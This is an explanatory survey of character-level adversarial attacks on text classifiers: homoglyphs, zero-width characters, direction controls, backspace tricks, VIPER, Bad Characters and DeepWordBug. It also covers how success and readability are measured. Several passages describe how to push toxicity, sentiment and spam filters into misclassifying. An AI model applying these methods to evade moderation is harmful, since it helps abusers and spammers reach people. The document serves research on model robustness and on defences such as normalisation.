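Look-alike and invisible characters affect a word-level model the same way any misspelling does. A byte-level model has an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes, so it never lacks a token, but it receives a sequence that seldom or never appeared inside an English word in its training data.

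In an example from Boucher and colleagues, the fragments show up in the output of an English-to-French translation model. When they put one invisible character after the first letter of "about" in "And I think about my father", the translation contained "un bout de course", apparently because "bout" is a French word. When they put one inside "father" and another after "think", the translation mentioned "ma masse adipeuse" ("my body fat"), evidently because the model had processed "fat" as a word.

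### Five kinds of edit

Researchers often discuss these edits together, but they differ in what a reader can notice and in what the software receives.

| Edit | Example | Displayed text | Model's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible look-alike | "0" for "o", "é" for "e" | Slightly different | A different character |
| Homoglyph | Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a" | The same | A different character |
| Invisible character | Zero-width space inside a word | The same | An extra character |
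| Direction control | "4321" after a control that reverses it | 1234 | 4321 and the control |
| Deletion character | "fox", a backspace, "ol" | fool | foxol and the backspace |

The border between visible look-alikes and homoglyphs depends partly on the font. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which tests such edits on program code submitted to GPT models, reserves the term "true" homoglyphs for characters meant to share a glyph in Unicode. The Unicode Consortium lists these separately from characters that people often confuse. Invisible characters also depend on the font. If it lacks a glyph for a rare character, it usually displays a box or question mark, which readers would notice, so an attacker can't use just any rare character.

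Direction controls exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left and often appear in the same document as English. Some of them override the normal order. In an example by Boucher and colleagues, the reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321, and the French translation gives the account number as 4321. Their method can store a text of n characters in 2ⁿ⁻¹ different ways that all look the same, which is 512 ways for a ten-letter word.

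Deletion characters are left over from older ways of controlling a display. An attack that uses them depends on display software that carries out the deletion, while the model still receives the deleted letter. Most systems leave deleted text out of what they copy, so the attack doesn't spread easily by copying, and the attacker normally has to submit the stored codes directly.

### VIPER: look-alikes at random

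*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) introduced VIPER ("visual perturber"), a program that replaces letters with similar-looking characters. It replaces each character independently with probability p. It never queries the classifier, so it cannot target the words that matter most to the classification.

Even a small probability p of changing each letter affects many words. A word with n letters stays unchanged with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for "refinance" is 39% when p is 0.1 and 1% when p is 0.4.

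The replacement comes from a list of up to 20 "neighbours". Eger and colleagues compiled such lists in three ways:

- The image-based method draws each character on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels and compares the 576 brightness values. It finds characters that only look similar, such as "Λ" for "A" or "1" for "i".
- The description-based method uses the official Unicode names and picks characters whose names mention the same letter in the same case. It finds "è" for "e", but also the Cyrillic "и" for "i", which looks more like a reversed "n".
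- The "easy" list has a single hand-picked substitute for each letter, the same letter with an accent or other mark above or below it.

Eger and colleagues ran their VIPER attacks with the description-based and easy lists, because one of their defences relied on images of the characters. Most of VIPER's edits are therefore visible. They mention the Cyrillic "а" as an even simpler substitution they could have used.

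They also checked which characters a language model represents as similar. They extended ELMo, which builds word representations from characters, to cover 30,000 Unicode characters and examined the embeddings it learned. Apart from a few very common cases, a letter's nearest neighbours looked nothing like it, so the model had learned almost nothing about the shapes of letters from ordinary text. The nearest neighbours of "i", for example, were mostly Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, apparently selected at random.

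Eger and colleagues did not test sentiment analysis. The closest task they tested was toxic-comment detection, where scores fell less than on the other tasks. A part-of-speech tagger kept less than 60% of its original score when VIPER replaced 40% of the characters, while the toxic-comment classifier did not lose 30% of its score until VIPER replaced 90%.

That comparison understates the damage to the toxic-comment classifier. Its score was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. If the original score was close to 1, a 30% loss leaves about 0.7, so about 60% of its advantage over guessing is lost.

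For each system, the description-based and easy lists reduced performance by nearly the same amount. People, by contrast, copied out text altered with the easy list almost as accurately as unaltered text. There is no reason to expect a model that has not learned what letters look like to treat "ĉ" as closer to "c" than a character that looks less similar.

The toxicity level is the sum of the classifier's probabilities for six kinds of toxicity. At p = 0.1 with the description-based list, it fell for 24.1% of toxic comments and rose for only 3.2% of harmless ones. Any decrease counted, so the share of toxic comments whose label changed may be smaller. The effect depended heavily on where the random edits fell. In one comment, altering the insult lowered the level from 3.29 to 0.11, while in another, a mark over the "h" of "he" barely changed it. Eger and colleagues listed 20 offensive words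 by hand, and VIPER had altered at least one of them in 55% of the successful attacks.

### The zero-width attack

In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) use VADER, a free sentiment tool, to find the negative words in a sentence, and then insert invisible characters into them. One version of the attack puts a single character in the middle of each negative word. The other puts one in every gap between letters, so "hate" gets three.

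The effect of inserting invisible characters between the letters of "hate" in "I hate this album" depends on how the software handles unfamiliar input. A word-level model may replace "hate" with UNK, or drop it and process only "I this album". A character-level model may receive "h", UNK, "a", UNK, "t", UNK, "e". If it drops unknown characters instead, the original word is restored and the attack has no effect.

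Pajola and Conti tested these possibilities with six sentiment classifiers trained on Sentiment140, a collection of 1.6 million tweets. They altered about 75,000 negative tweets and counted how many each classifier labelled positive. These counts include tweets that the classifier mislabelled even without an attack.

| Classifier | Unknown tokens | No attack | One per word | Every gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
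| Linear, characters | Dropped | 12.1% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| Linear, words | Dropped | 14.9% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Recurrent network, characters | Dropped | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Recurrent network, characters | UNK | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Recurrent network, words | Dropped | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Recurrent network, words | UNK | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |

One invisible character is enough to remove a word from a word-level network's input, so more of them add nothing. For the character-level network that keeps UNK, each extra one adds noise. The same network is immune if it drops unknown characters. (Its error rate even fell slightly, which the attack itself can't explain. Perhaps the program made other small changes when it split the tweets into words and joined them again.)

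The linear character-level classifier also drops what it doesn't recognise, but the attack still works because the classifier counts runs of up to five characters. An invisible character inside "hate" breaks up that run, and dropping the unfamiliar runs doesn't restore it. So it matters whether the software removes the invisible character before or after it forms tokens.

Each classifier mislabelled fewer than 40% of the altered tweets. Pajola and Conti suggest that a tweet's sentiment often depends on a combination of words, so hiding the obviously negative ones isn't always enough to change the label.

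They then submitted 1,094 hateful tweets to commercial services without knowing how the services worked. Four of the services measured sentiment. The table gives the median negativity score, where 1 is the most negative.

| Service | Original | One per word | Every gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IBM Watson Natural Language Understanding | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
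| Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Google's results resemble those of the word-level networks, where the first inserted character has the full effect. The scores from IBM and Microsoft kept falling as more characters were inserted, as expected of a character-level model that keeps UNK. Amazon's service may have removed the characters or ignored them. These are guesses from outside the companies, which may have changed their systems after Pajola and Conti told all four about the attack.

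Services that detect offensive language proved harder to mislead. With an invisible character in every gap, the median toxicity score from Google's Perspective API fell from 0.95 to 0.83, and the median from Microsoft's Content Moderator fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Pajola and Conti counted both as vulnerable, but their standard was lenient, since any clear shift in the scores qualified. A shift in the median also doesn't show how many tweets would have crossed a moderator's threshold. They found that the attack affected 11 of 12 services, including translators and tools that estimate a writer's mood or personality, and that it strongly affected 8.

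### Bad Characters: searching for the best edits

The zero-width attack follows a fixed rule. Boucher and colleagues instead searched for the edits that would do the most harm, using four of the kinds in the table above: homoglyphs, invisible characters, direction controls and deletion characters. Given a model f and a text x, the attacker looks for an altered text x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x), with dist(x, x′) ≤ b

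where b is the perturbation budget, the number of edits the attacker may make. In a targeted attack, f(x′) must also be a particular label that the attacker has chosen. Boucher and colleagues tried budgets from 0 to 5.

Each unit of the budget allows one invisible character, one homoglyph, one swapped pair of characters, or one extra character followed by a backspace. These edits differ in size. Each swap requires ten control characters, so five swaps add 50 characters to the stored text.

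The search uses differential evolution, a method that needs only the model's outputs and no gradients. Each candidate is a list of numbers that records which edits to make and where. The program begins with 32 random candidates. In each round it builds a challenger to every candidate by combining three others, a, b and c:

challenger = a + F × (b − c)

F is a fixed number that controls the size of the step. The challenger takes some of its numbers from this formula and the rest from the candidate it may replace. It replaces that candidate if its edits work at least as well against the model. After at most ten rounds, the program returns the best text it has found. The search presumably takes several hundred queries or more per text. Boucher and colleagues allowed unlimited queries, which a real service might not.

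For sentiment, they attacked a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) that sorts short texts into six emotions. They used 500 texts and tried to force each of the six labels in turn. With up to five edits, the most effective kind of edit succeeded in 79.2% of attempts. Because one of the six target labels is the correct one, an attacker would succeed about 17% of the time against an accurate model without any edits. The result doesn't compare directly with those on film reviews, because separating good reviews from bad ones is a different task.

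Invisible characters had no effect on this model. They also failed against a BERT model that finds names in text and against a toxic-comment classifier from IBM, although the other three kinds of edit lowered the IBM classifier's performance by up to 75%.

A deletion attack used five edits to add stray letters to "You are a coward and a fool", along with backspace characters that delete them. Without the backspaces, the stored text is "You akre aq Acoward and a fovJol". A screen that carries out the deletions shows the original insult, but the classifier's estimate that the sentence is toxic fell from 96.8% to 8.2%.

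Invisible characters did work against RoBERTa on textual entailment, a task in which the model judges whether two sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. Five zero-width spaces reduced the probability it assigned to a contradiction between "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud" from 99.8% to 0.3%. The best success rate for targeted attacks on this model was 80.0% when the attacker received the probability of each label and 79.6% when the attacker received only the label, against a baseline of about 33% for three labels. Hiding the probabilities therefore hardly protected the model from an attacker with unlimited queries.

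Boucher and colleagues also compared their invisible edits with five earlier attacks that make visible changes. With a budget of ten, the invisible edits were about as effective against RoBERTa. The researchers point out that their attacker could keep adding edits, since readers would see no difference. Budgets are usually set to limit the loss of legibility, but the one in this experiment doesn't measure any such loss.

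Some edits transferred between systems. In a test with 20 sentences, text altered to mislead Google Translate also lowered the quality of Microsoft's translations, and vice versa. TextAttack, a toolkit for researching attacks on language models, now includes the Bad Characters method.

### What happens before the model

The same edit can corrupt the input to one model but not another, because software may alter the text before the model receives it. The table shows what some common processing steps do to three versions of "refinance". "(BS)" is a backspace, which deletes the "x" on the screen.

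| Step before the model | refinаnce (Cyrillic "а") | refin(ZWSP)ance | refinx(BS)ance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace unknown characters with UNK | refin, UNK, nce | refin, UNK, ance | refinx, UNK, ance |
| Delete unknown characters | refinnce | refinance | refinxance |
| Apply standard Unicode normalisation | No change | No change | No change |
| Map look-alikes to Latin letters | refinance | No change | No change |
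| Split into bytes | 10 bytes | 12 bytes | 11 bytes |

Deleting unknown characters repairs only the word with the zero-width space. It turns the homoglyph into a missing letter and leaves the unwanted "x" in place. This probably explains most of the pattern in Bad Characters. Boucher and colleagues suspected that some tokenizers ignore the invisible characters, and BERT's standard tokenizer does delete control and formatting characters before it splits the text. That undoes the invisible-character attack, but deleting the direction controls leaves the letters in the wrong order, and deleting a backspace doesn't remove the letter before it. RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes and keeps the invisible characters, so all four kinds of edit can reach the model.

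If a model's vocabulary includes Cyrillic letters, a word altered with Cyrillic homoglyphs gets its own tokens instead of UNK, but those tokens rarely or never appeared in the model's English training text. Messaging systems can also change a message, so Salman and colleagues checked that their invisible edits survived delivery to a phone before using them to test spam filters.

Standard Unicode normalisation gives a common form to different ways of writing what Unicode regards as the same character, which is a different task from replacing homoglyphs. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms. All four break characters down according to a fixed list and put any accents in a standard order. NFC and NFKC then recombine letters and accents where possible. NFKC and NFKD also remove many differences of style.

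| Character | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "e" followed by a separate accent | é | é |
| The joined letters "ﬁ" | No change | fi |
| Superscript "⁵" | No change | 5 |
| Wide Latin "ａ" | No change | a |
| Cyrillic "а" | No change | No change |
| Zero-width space | No change | No change |

Unicode normalization leaves Cyrillic "а" unchanged because the character has no decomposition: Unicode defines it as a separate letter from Latin "a". Accents also survive, unless the software splits them from their letters and then deletes them. The uncased version of BERT does this, so it would presumably turn many of VIPER's accented letters back into plain ones.

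Mapping characters by appearance requires a separate table. The Unicode Consortium publishes one with about 6,565 entries, which maps Cyrillic "а" to Latin "a", for example. But paultendo notes in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the table is meant for detecting suspicious text, not for rewriting it. According to paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc*, the Ethereum Name Service, which gives readable names to cryptocurrency addresses, normalises each name first and checks it for look-alikes later. NFKC and the table can also disagree. NFKC converts the old-fashioned long "ſ" to "s", the letter it stands for, while the table maps it to "f", the letter it resembles.

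## How much may be changed, and how success is counted

Researchers limit how much an attack may change a text, because an unlimited attack could change a sentiment classifier's output by replacing a hostile review with a friendly one, which would reveal nothing about the classifier. This limit, called a perturbation budget, varies so much between papers that two attacks with similar success rates may damage the text to very different degrees.

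### Edit distance

The usual unit is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions of single characters. Write |a| for the number of characters in text a, a₁ for its first character and a′ for the rest. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, use the standard definition, which works through the two texts from the front:

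- d(a, b) = |a| if b is empty
- d(a, b) = |b| if a is empty
- d(a, b) = d(a′, b′) if a₁ = b₁
- d(a, b) = 1 + min[ d(a′, b′), d(a′, b), d(a, b′) ] otherwise

The last line applies when the texts begin with different characters. One can then substitute the first character of a, delete it, or insert the first character of b in front of it. Each edit adds 1 to the distance, and the formula uses the edit that leaves the smallest distance between the remaining texts.

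Take "free" and the misspelling "fere". Both begin with "f", so d(free, fere) = d(ree, ere). The next characters differ, which leaves three options:

| First step | What remains | Cost of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute "e" for "r" | d(ee, re) | 1 | 2 |
| Delete "r" | d(ee, ere) | 1 | 2 |
| Insert "e" before "r" | d(ree, re) | 1 | 2 |

The distance is 2 in either direction, as it is for any swap of two different neighbouring letters. A swap changes two positions and leaves the length unchanged, so no single edit can reproduce it: a substitution changes only one position, and an insertion or deletion changes the length. Every other single edit, including adding or removing a space, gives a distance of 1.

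Not everyone counts this way. Pruthi and colleagues treat a swap as one edit, like the rest.

### The budgets in use

Gao and colleagues limited DeepWordBug, their attack that misspells the words that matter most, to a total edit distance of 30. This allows it to change 30 words if each gets one insertion, deletion or substitution, but only 15 if each gets a swap, which has an edit distance of two. Swaps did worst in their comparison of the four edits, and they attributed this to the larger edit distance. The algorithm keeps editing until it reaches the limit, even if the label changes earlier.

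Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *TextBugger*, set no limit on the number of edits. Their attack, which chooses the best alteration for each word, has to keep the new text similar in meaning to the old one. A neural network called the Universal Sentence Encoder converts each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists p and q is the cosine of the angle between them:

S(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

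Identical texts score 1. The attack gives up on a text if the score falls to 0.8.

| Attack | Limit | Texts | What the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (Gao and colleagues) | Total edit distance of 30 | Enron emails, 190 words on average | 30 words, or 15 with swaps |
| TextBugger (Li and colleagues) | Similarity above 0.8 | IMDB reviews, 216 words; Rotten Tomatoes reviews, 32 words | No fixed number; on average 1% to 9% of the words in IMDB reviews and 3% to 6% in Rotten Tomatoes reviews, in black-box attacks |
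| Pruthi and colleagues | One or two edits to inner letters | Single sentences from film reviews | One or two words |
| VIPER (Eger and colleagues) | Each character changes with probability p | Sentences and online comments | About 10% of characters at p = 0.1, 80% at p = 0.8 |
| Bad Characters | Up to five invisible edits | Short texts | No visible change |
| Salman and colleagues | One character per listed keyword | 300 spam text messages | Every word on a list of 500 |

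Text length matters as much as the limit itself. Gao and colleagues point out that 30 edited words are 16% of an average Enron email, to show how little their attack changes. But they used the same limit on AG's News, whose short news items average 41 words, and there it covers 74% of the text. It would cover all but two words of a 32-word film review.

Li and colleagues ran DeepWordBug for comparison and had it change 10% of the words, about 22 in an IMDB review and 3 in a Rotten Tomatoes review. The name "DeepWordBug" therefore refers to attacks of quite different strength in the two papers.

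The limit in the SMS study is less clear. Salman and colleagues compiled the 500 most frequent keywords in their spam and write that each may change by at most one character. Their formula, however, allows at most one changed word per message. A message with six listed words could therefore have six misspellings under the written rule but only one under the formula.

### Why no single number captures readability

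Edit distance weights all characters and positions equally, unlike readers. The table shows five ways to alter "friend", where "(ZWSP)" stands for a zero-width space.

| Altered word | Edit distance | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| friеnd (Cyrillic "е") | 1 | The original word |
| fri(ZWSP)end | 1 | The original word |
| frxend | 1 | An odd misspelling |
| fiend | 1 | A different word |
| freind | 2 | A very common misspelling |

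The edit with the largest edit distance is easier to read than two with smaller distances. Text-direction control characters distort this measure even more, because each swap in Bad Characters has an edit distance of at least 10 but leaves the displayed text unchanged.

An edit can produce another real word. Gao and colleagues consider this very unlikely because so few of the possible strings of letters are words. That argument works for strings picked at random, but real words tend to be close in spelling to other real words. Substituting one letter turns "This is not funny" into "This is now funny". A classifier that then changes its label is right to do so, and it is a mistake to count the change as a successful attack. The rules that Pruthi and colleagues use would protect "not", which is both short and a stopword, but would still allow "friend" to become "fiend".

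Reading experiments give a better idea of how much edits hinder a reader. A text that circulated widely on the internet claimed that Cambridge researchers had found the order of letters inside a word to be unimportant. No such research existed, so Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested the idea in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*. They tracked the eye movements of 30 Durham University students reading 80 sentences in which neighbouring letters were swapped in every content word longer than four letters, or about 40% of all words.

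| Position of the swap | Words per minute | Slower by |
|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 255 | |
| Inside the word | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning of the word | 163 | 36% |

(The authors' manuscript lists 12% for inner letters, but its reading speeds work out to 11%.) The students answered comprehension questions accurately, but half said they had not understood a few words. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, an eye-tracking study of younger and older adults, found the same order. Inner swaps added about 0.3 seconds to the reading time for a sentence, end swaps 0.5 seconds, and beginning swaps 0.9 seconds.

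These results support the rule against editing first and last letters, but the rule isn't enough to keep a word readable. A web page by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge gives the example "rrceaesh" for "research", which keeps both outer letters but is hard to read because the inner ones have moved so far.

Rayner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with substituted letters. Their examples "probelm", "pncblem" and "prkylem" all have an edit distance of 2 from "problem". Swapping inner letters, as in "probelm", slowed readers by 11%. Substituting letters of similar shape, as in "pncblem", doubled reading time, and substituting dissimilar letters, as in "prkylem", tripled it. The two experiments may have altered different shares of the words, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

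A similarity floor like TextBugger's looks like a way around this, since it is supposed to measure meaning. The trouble is that the encoder is itself a neural network that misspellings can confuse. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran many attacks on a BERT model that sorts AG's News items by topic, including their own, Charmer, which searches for the smallest edit. Four of the results show how far the two measures can disagree:

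| Attack | What it changes | Average edit distance | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Characters | 3.7 | 0.95 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 11.8 | 0.78 |
| BAE-R | Whole words | 15.1 | 0.97 |
| TextFooler | Whole words | 53.2 | 0.84 |

DeepWordBug changed less than BAE-R by edit distance but much more by similarity, where its average was below TextBugger's minimum of 0.8. BAE-R replaces words with others that BERT finds likely in the same place, so the encoder receives text that resembles normal English. But a word that fits the sentence may still alter its meaning. In a study cited by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, 56.5% of the texts altered by a different word-replacement attack no longer meant the same thing.

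Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, argue that there is no easy way to choose a similarity threshold that guarantees the correct label still applies. They tested attacks on classifiers for propaganda and other misinformation, and replaced the threshold with a score for each altered text:

score = C × M × (1 − d(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|))

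One score for an attack's success multiplies three factors. The first is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 if it did not. The second is a similarity in meaning between 0 and 1, computed by another neural network. The third is a similarity in characters based on edit distance and adjusted for length, so one edit lowers it much more in a sentence than in an article. The score needs no arbitrary cut-off for similarity, but it has the faults of both similarity measures. Przybyła and colleagues read the 80 texts with the highest scores from one attack that replaces words, and in 14 of them the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer be correct.

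### What readers can still do

Because no formula settles whether a text is still readable, several groups asked people.

Li and colleagues hired 297 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge film reviews and online comments. Each text got three judgments, and every altered text had already misled a classifier. The workers judged 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts correctly. They were also asked to mark anything that looked wrong, and they found 30.1% of the errors TextBugger had introduced and 38.0% of the mistakes already there. Inserted spaces were easiest to spot. The workers often noticed "0" in place of "o" but seldom "1" in place of "l".

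The task was lenient, however. A worker could get half the answers right by guessing, and could judge the sentiment of a 216-word review with ten altered words from the remaining words. The result shows that the texts kept their overall sentiment, but it doesn't establish that people could read the altered words. Some of TextBugger's alterations are also ordinary synonyms, which are easy to read.

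In Pruthi's study, readers correctly judged 48 of 50 altered reviews and 49 of 50 unaltered ones. They had less context to work with, since each text was a single sentence. The one-review difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. If the true rate for altered reviews were only about 86%, 48 out of 50 would still be within the range of chance.

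Eger and colleagues set a harder task, which required more than a general impression of the text. Six university employees and students had to type out the original of sentences that VIPER had altered. Even with 80% of the characters replaced, they got at least 93% of the characters right on average, whichever list of substitutes VIPER used. On the easy list, which only adds marks such as accents to letters, they reproduced 75% of the sentences exactly. They reproduced 72.5% of unaltered sentences exactly, because people also make mistakes when they copy clean text.

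At 93% accuracy per character, readers would get every letter of a nine-letter word right only about half the time if the errors were spread evenly. Presumably the errors cluster in the hardest words, so readers do better than that on most words. Eger and colleagues add that numbers are especially hard to recover. Context helps a reader guess a damaged word but is little help with a damaged price or telephone number. This gives spammers one more reason to leave such details unchanged, as the attacks in the SMS study had to.

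None of these experiments used spam. The participants had agreed to read the texts, and most had a question to answer, whereas someone who receives an unwanted message can delete it after two words. Nobody asked the participants whether they would trust the sender, follow a link or buy anything. A reader may understand "refniance" and still take it as proof of a scam. If the misspellings halved the response rate, the spammer would have to get twice as many messages through to receive the same number of responses.

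### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Papers report the outcome of an attack in two main ways. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of texts whose label the attack changes, among those the classifier labelled correctly beforehand. A stronger attack lowers the first and raises the second.

If A is the accuracy before the attack and A* the accuracy under attack, then

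attack success rate = (A − A*) / A

With one edit per sentence, Pruthi and colleagues lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Of every 1,000 sentences, BERT labeled 903 correctly before the attack and 458 after it, so the attack succeeded on 445 of 903, a success rate of about 49%. With two edits, accuracy fell to 24.6% and the success rate rose to about 73%.

The formula assumes that texts the classifier already mislabeled stay mislabeled. If the attack alters those texts too, the classifier may label some of them correctly by accident, which makes the calculated success rate too low.

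The choice of measure can change how two classifiers compare. When Pruthi and colleagues allowed a single swap, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 64.1%, and the word-level network's fell from 79.2% to 64.3%. The two ended with almost the same accuracy, but the attack's success rate, the share of originally correct answers it broke, was 29% against BERT and 19% against the network. Someone choosing a classifier would care most about remaining accuracy, while success rate is more useful for comparing attacks.

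Gao and colleagues report a third figure, the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy. On the Enron emails, the best of their scoring methods lowered a word-level network's accuracy from 96.4% to 25.8%, a drop of 70.6 percentage points, which they list as a decrease of 73%. The formula above gives the same number, so their figure is an estimate of the success rate.

For spam, even a correct success rate may not measure how useful an attack is to spammers. The Enron figure also counts legitimate emails that the network labelled as spam after the attack. Przybyła and colleagues addressed this problem with a separate test that attacked only harmful texts the classifier had caught. Attacks on propaganda and rumours generally scored higher than in the general test, while those on fact-checking scored lower.

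### The cost in queries

A budget limits the changes to the text, but an attack also needs information, which in the black-box case it gets by querying the classifier. The most thorough method is to try every text within the allowed edit distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of such texts. For a 200-character text made up of the 26 letters and the space, the limit is about 11,000 texts within one edit and 127 million within two. This is why Pruthi's program could try every permitted single edit but used a shortcut for pairs of edits.

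Other attacks first estimate which words matter, querying the classifier roughly once per word. Przybyła and colleagues counted the queries used by DeepWordBug and by a genetic algorithm that replaces whole words and repeatedly recombines its most promising attempts. They averaged the counts over four classifiers.

| Text | DeepWordBug: queries | DeepWordBug: decisions changed | Genetic: queries | Genetic: decisions changed |
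|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 27 | 26% | 887 | 84% |
| Claims with evidence | 54 | 31% | 846 | 77% |
| Threads of Twitter posts | 236 | 19% | 2,605 | 53% |
| News articles | 391 | 33% | 1,741 | 81% |

On single sentences, the genetic algorithm changed about three times as many decisions but needed more than 30 times as many queries. Which attack is the greater threat depends on how many submissions the service accepts before it blocks the sender. Przybyła and colleagues set no limit on queries, because services differ and because an attacker who has the training data can build a substitute classifier and query that instead.

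Li and colleagues measured TextBugger's running time rather than its number of queries. It took 33 seconds per IMDB review against Google's sentiment service and 0.03 seconds against fastText, a downloadable model from Facebook. Most of that difference is probably due to how quickly each system answers. VIPER makes no queries, so it would work even for a sender who never learns what the filter decided.

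## DeepWordBug: misspelling the words that matter most

DeepWordBug queries a classifier to identify the words its decision depends on, then misspells them. Gao and colleagues presented it at an IEEE security workshop in May 2018 and also wrote a longer version of the paper with more experiments. The attack is black-box, but it needs a classifier that returns a score, because removing a single word seldom changes the label, so labels alone would be little help in identifying which words matter.

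### Four ways to score a word

To estimate how much each word contributes to the decision, Gao and colleagues compare the classifier's scores for two texts that differ by one word. Write x₁ … xₙ for the words of a text, and F for the score that the classifier gives to the label it chose for the full text. The importance of the word xᵢ is then one of these:

- Replace-1 = F(x₁ … xᵢ … xₙ) − F(x₁ … UNK … xₙ)
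- Temporal Head = F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)
- Temporal Tail = F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ)
- Combined = Temporal Head + λ × Temporal Tail

Replace-1 replaces one word with the unknown token, which has the same effect on a word-level model as misspelling the word. Temporal Head adds words one at a time from the beginning of the text and measures how much each one changes the model's score. Temporal Tail does the same from the end. In the Combined score, the attacker chooses λ, the weight given to the Tail score.

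The scores can disagree when one word's effect depends on another. Take a toy spam filter like the earlier one, with weights of +1.0 for "save" and for "thousands", +0.5 for "today", +0.3 for UNK, 0 for "you" and "could", and a bias of −1.5. It adds a further +1.0 if "save" comes directly before "thousands". The message "you could save thousands today" then has z = 2.0 and a spam probability of 0.88. For the word "thousands":

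- Replace-1 = F(you could save thousands today) − F(you could save UNK today) = 0.88 − 0.57 = 0.31
- Head = F(you could save thousands) − F(you could save) = 0.82 − 0.38 = 0.44
- Tail = F(thousands today) − F(today) = 0.50 − 0.27 = 0.23

| Word | Replace-1 | Head | Tail | Combined (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| you | −0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| could | −0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| save | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
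| thousands | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| today | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The bonus goes to "thousands" under Head, where the text grows from the front, and to "save" under Tail, where it grows from the back, because those are the words that complete the pair. "You" and "could" have negative Replace-1 scores because UNK counts more towards spam than they do, so misspelling them would make the message look more like spam.

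Scoring an average Enron email takes about 190 queries, one per word, or 380 for the Combined score. Gao and colleagues say the Head score takes little computation because a recurrent network processes words in order and can produce a prediction after each one in a single pass. But someone who sees only the final output of a commercial service would have to submit the first word, then the first two, and so on, as separate queries. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) report that scoring their emails with Replace-1 took hours, and they consider it impractical for real attackers, who have limited access and want to avoid detection.

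### Spending the budget

Once every word has a score, the program misspells the words in order, from the highest score down, until it has used up the permitted edit distance. It misspells a word by randomly swapping two neighbouring letters, or by deleting, inserting or substituting one. It doesn't query the classifier again to compare misspellings, and it can change a word's first or last letter.

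In the toy message, misspelling "thousands" lowers the spam probability from 0.88 to 0.57. Misspelling "save" as well lowers it to 0.40, which is below a threshold of 0.5, and adding "today" lowers it to 0.35. If the budget allows more changes, the program also misspells "you" and "could", and the probability rises back to 0.50. Extra misspellings can undo earlier gains in this way when the program doesn't check the probability after each change and the classifier treats the unknown token as evidence for the original label.

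Gao and colleagues give an example from the Enron data, a loan advertisement that begins with "breaking news" and includes the question "would you ref inance if you knew you 'd save thousands?" DeepWordBug changed "news" to "nwes" and "thousands" to "thuosands". These two swaps, with an edit distance of 4, lowered the network's spam score from 0.9995 to 0.1356.

The spammer had already split "refinance", and neither its second half nor "Interest" was in the network's vocabulary. The network therefore received 22 tokens, two of them UNK, and still classified the message as spam with near certainty. Two more unknown words reversed the decision. Converted back into a sum like the toy filter's z, the score fell from about 7.6 to −1.9, a large drop for two words to cause.

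Gao and colleagues concede that people can see such changes, but argue that the altered texts still count as adversarial because readers understand them as before. Whether readers notice the changes depends on their task. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review scientific papers, found that people comparing long articles were fairly poor at identifying the ones DeepWordBug had altered. When told to look for an attack, they located the changes with 96% accuracy.

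### Results on spam and reviews

The longer version of the paper covers eight datasets: the Enron emails, four sets of Amazon and Yelp reviews, and three sets of texts sorted by topic. Gao and colleagues attacked a word-level LSTM, which is a recurrent network that carries information from word to word, and a character-level CNN, which looks for patterns in short runs of characters. They limited their changes to an edit distance of 30 per text.

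Against the CNN, the program scores single characters and replaces the ones it chooses with spaces. In one news item it turned "could" into "co ld" and "reform" into "ref rm", and the label changed from world news to science and technology.

The table compares the four scores with two other ways of choosing what to change, at random and by the gradient. Each average is the drop in accuracy relative to the original accuracy, averaged over all eight datasets.

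| Choice of words or characters | LSTM: Enron accuracy | LSTM: average loss | CNN: Enron accuracy | CNN: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.4% | | 95.6% | |
| Random | 67.8% | 7% | 85.5% | 11% |
| Gradient | 76.7% | 16% | 69.0% | 22% |
| Replace-1 | 39.1% | 63% | 76.4% | 49% |
| Head | 56.3% | 44% | 85.1% | 11% |
| Tail | 25.8% | 68% | 78.7% | 32% |
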